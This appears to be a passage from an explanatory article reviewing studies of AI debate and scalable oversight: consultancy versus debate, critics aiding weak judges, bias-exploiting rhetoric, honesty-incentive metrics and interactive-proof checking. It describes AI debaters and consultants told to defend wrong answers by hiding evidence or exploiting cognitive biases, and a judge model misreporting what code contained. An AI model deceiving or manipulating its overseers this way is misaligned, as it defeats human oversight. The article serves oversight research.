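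When human consultants defended the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. In about half of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A consultant defending the banquet can leave out the Kudos Room scene, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know to ask about it. In a debate, the opponent would quote the scene.

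The mistakes in debates had different causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in a third, the judge had stopped too early, for instance right after switching to the other answer. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters and a rule requiring another round to prevent many of these mistakes. Better consultants, however, would presumably hide evidence more skilfully. GPT-4 was so bad at arguing for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). This may be why debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing.

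The difference between 84% and 74% was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers also introduced consultancy a few months after they began collecting debates, so the participants and their experience differed slightly between the two.

### More persuasive models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters and did find an advantage for debate. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. As before, judges could see verified quotes but not the story.

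| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Every transcript was limited to 900 words, so judges had about the same amount to read in a debate as in a consultancy. The human error rate fell from 22% in consultancy to 12% in debate without much extra reading, but the experiment couldn't show whether debates would be shorter without the limit. Khan and colleagues had trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best, so the judges were not typical online workers.

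With model judges, the researchers also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. Debaters defending the right answer gained more from the extra skill than those defending the wrong one. Training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. In a debate, training a model to be more convincing may help the judge reach the right answer, at least when the debaters can quote from a text.

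### What the hidden text contributes

Researchers hide the story from the judge to imitate a model that is more capable than its judge. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing an expert who thinks better with one who knows more. The method is practical because the researchers know the answer and can give any judge the story afterwards. But it makes the experiments an easier test for debate in two ways.

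A judge without the story can do little better than guess, so almost any relevant quote helps. Part of the gain may come from finding evidence, which Parrish's judges could use without a debate. Neither side can fake the quotes, but in a debate about surgery, both sides could quote the same textbook correctly and still disagree about what it implies for the patient.

The comparison with consultancy exaggerates the value of replies too, because a judge in a debate always hears a case for the right answer, and a judge in a consultancy hears one only half of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects by adding a double consultancy, in which two models argue for opposing answers without responding to each other:

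| Judge's accuracy | One consultant | Two consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all of the gain came from hearing both sides. On the harder ones, debate added almost four more points. But judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, so a longer exchange doesn't seem to explain the extra gain.

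In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests from stories to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. The results were weaker when the judge could see all the information and lacked only the ability to use it, which is closer to the situation of a person supervising a more capable AI.

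### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why these results were mixed. They gave stronger models programming problems and logic puzzles, and weaker models judged whether the answers were right, with no information hidden from them. A critic, another copy of the stronger model, could agree or disagree with the answer, so no model had to argue against its own assessment. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the answer defended it without a critic.

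The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right answers and how well they identify wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything scores poorly even if most answers are right. The researchers also reviewed transcripts that ended in correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out independently.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, critic |
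|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mostly because the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points. They rejected right answers about as often as before.

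In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give an example of a useful objection from a programming problem. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, where a node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, when every other node hangs directly from the root, but the program checked only that *s* was at least *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge learned about the lower bound and tried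 *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. No such tree exists, because the minimum sum for three nodes is 5, and the judge rejected the program.

In the version without a critic, the judge checked the answer only within the proposer's framing of the problem. It tested whether the method worked on the given inputs but did not test whether the method's central condition was right. An anchored checker in the park problem makes the same kind of mistake. Elasky and colleagues found that inherited framing caused most errors on the logic puzzles, while on code the judges more often took shortcuts.

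A correct objection doesn't help a judge that doesn't test it. In another problem, the critic pointed out that a program failed for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table of checks that the program handled zero as a special case. The code contained no such case, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

Replies made almost no difference. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For a single verdict, a critique may therefore be nearly as good as a debate and take less time to read. This experiment didn't address whether replies are useful in training.

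Five pairs are too few to establish what makes debate work, especially since debate helped the more capable pairs and two of those had different tasks from the rest. The gain for the first pair also fell from 14 to about 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Still, the proposed test is easy to apply before using a critic. A user can check whether the critic classifies answers of known correctness better than the judge does, then read a few transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything.

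### Rhetoric and human judges

People can also give a persuasive statement more weight than it deserves. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias by adding jargon, padding, a logical fallacy, or early framing that anchors the reader.

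These changes shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually significant. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained the debaters to find what works best on people, and such training might make the effect larger.

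Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If equal numbers saw each order, that averages 52%, barely better than guessing between two suspects. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because there were only four stories and each always had the same side speaking first. The two in which the honest side spoke first may just have been easier.

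The study shows that an opponent's chance to reply doesn't cancel the effect of rhetoric. It can't show that debate made people less accurate, because it had no consultancy and no group without a debate. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others did (48% against 63%), but only 30% identified it. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave an explanation. They may have been more careful readers, but it would be worth testing whether telling judges to look for such evidence helps.

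### Scoring the incentive to be truthful

All these studies mainly measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure if the aim is to train honest models. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge who accepts everything it says is 95% accurate. That is better than in any of the debates above, but this judge would not penalize the model if it started lying.

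They propose to measure how much better a model does by telling the truth. Let *p*ₜ be the probability the judge gives to the right answer when a model argues for it, and *p*ₗ the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer when a model argues for that. The *agent score difference* is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*ₗ

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge who accepts everything.

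On this scale, the results of Michael and colleagues show a larger difference between debate and consultancy than the ten-point gap in accuracy suggests, because dishonest consultants still won fairly often. The scores here use the share of verdicts won in place of the judge's probabilities. Honest consultants won about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, which gives 0.79. Honest debaters won 84% of the time and dishonest ones 16%, which gives 1.66. Honesty therefore made a consultant about twice as likely to win and a debater about five times as likely.

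In a small demonstration with 100 primary-school maths problems and a model as the judge, debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than a baseline in which the judge answered without hearing any argument and the model was rewarded for agreeing. Questioning the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to manipulate. The measure depends on models lying skilfully when researchers tell them to. GPT-4 was bad at this in 2023, and a model that lies badly makes any method look safer than it is.

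### Accepting an answer only after enough checks

Debate needs two models with opposed incentives, but most chatbot users have only one model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a procedure for one model, based on interactive proofs. The person asks the model for details and checks them. They reject the answer if any check fails or time runs out, and accept it only after it passes a number of checks set in advance by a rule.

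A passed check counts as evidence only if a false answer would have had a known chance of failing it, however cleverly the model responds. Let *b* be the highest probability that a false answer passes a check done correctly, and *r* the probability that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the false answer through, so it passes with a probability of at most

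1 − *r*(1 − *b*)

The person keeps checking until this number, raised to the power of the number of passed checks, is no higher than the risk they will accept.

Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers. There is a quick random test that a wrong product fails at least half of the time, so *b* = 0.5. If the person accepts a 5% risk and the model always supplies what they need, the numbers are:

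| Checks done correctly | Passed checks needed | Right answers accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

The last row shows how much human error matters. Each extra check protects against a false answer but also adds a chance of rejecting a right one. Someone who gets one check in ten wrong could reject nearly half of the right answers.

Random checks also need a good chance of exposing the error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule's requirements at random, such as that no speaker has two overlapping sessions. If there are 20 requirements and a false schedule may violate only one, each check has a 5% chance of finding the problem. Even if the organiser made no mistakes, 59 checks would have to pass to bring the risk of missing the problem below 5%, whereas checking every requirement once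 would take only 20.

Zhang and colleagues proved these guarantees mathematically but have not tested the procedure with people. In simulations where a second model checked the answers, those accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

The question about Si would be hard to settle this way. A judge could check that every quote is genuine, but the wrong side's quotes about the gold watch are genuine too. A false answer can pass every check, so *b* is 1 and no number of verified quotes would justify accepting it. The judge would need a test that the banquet answer is likely to fail, and choosing that test requires already knowing something about the story.
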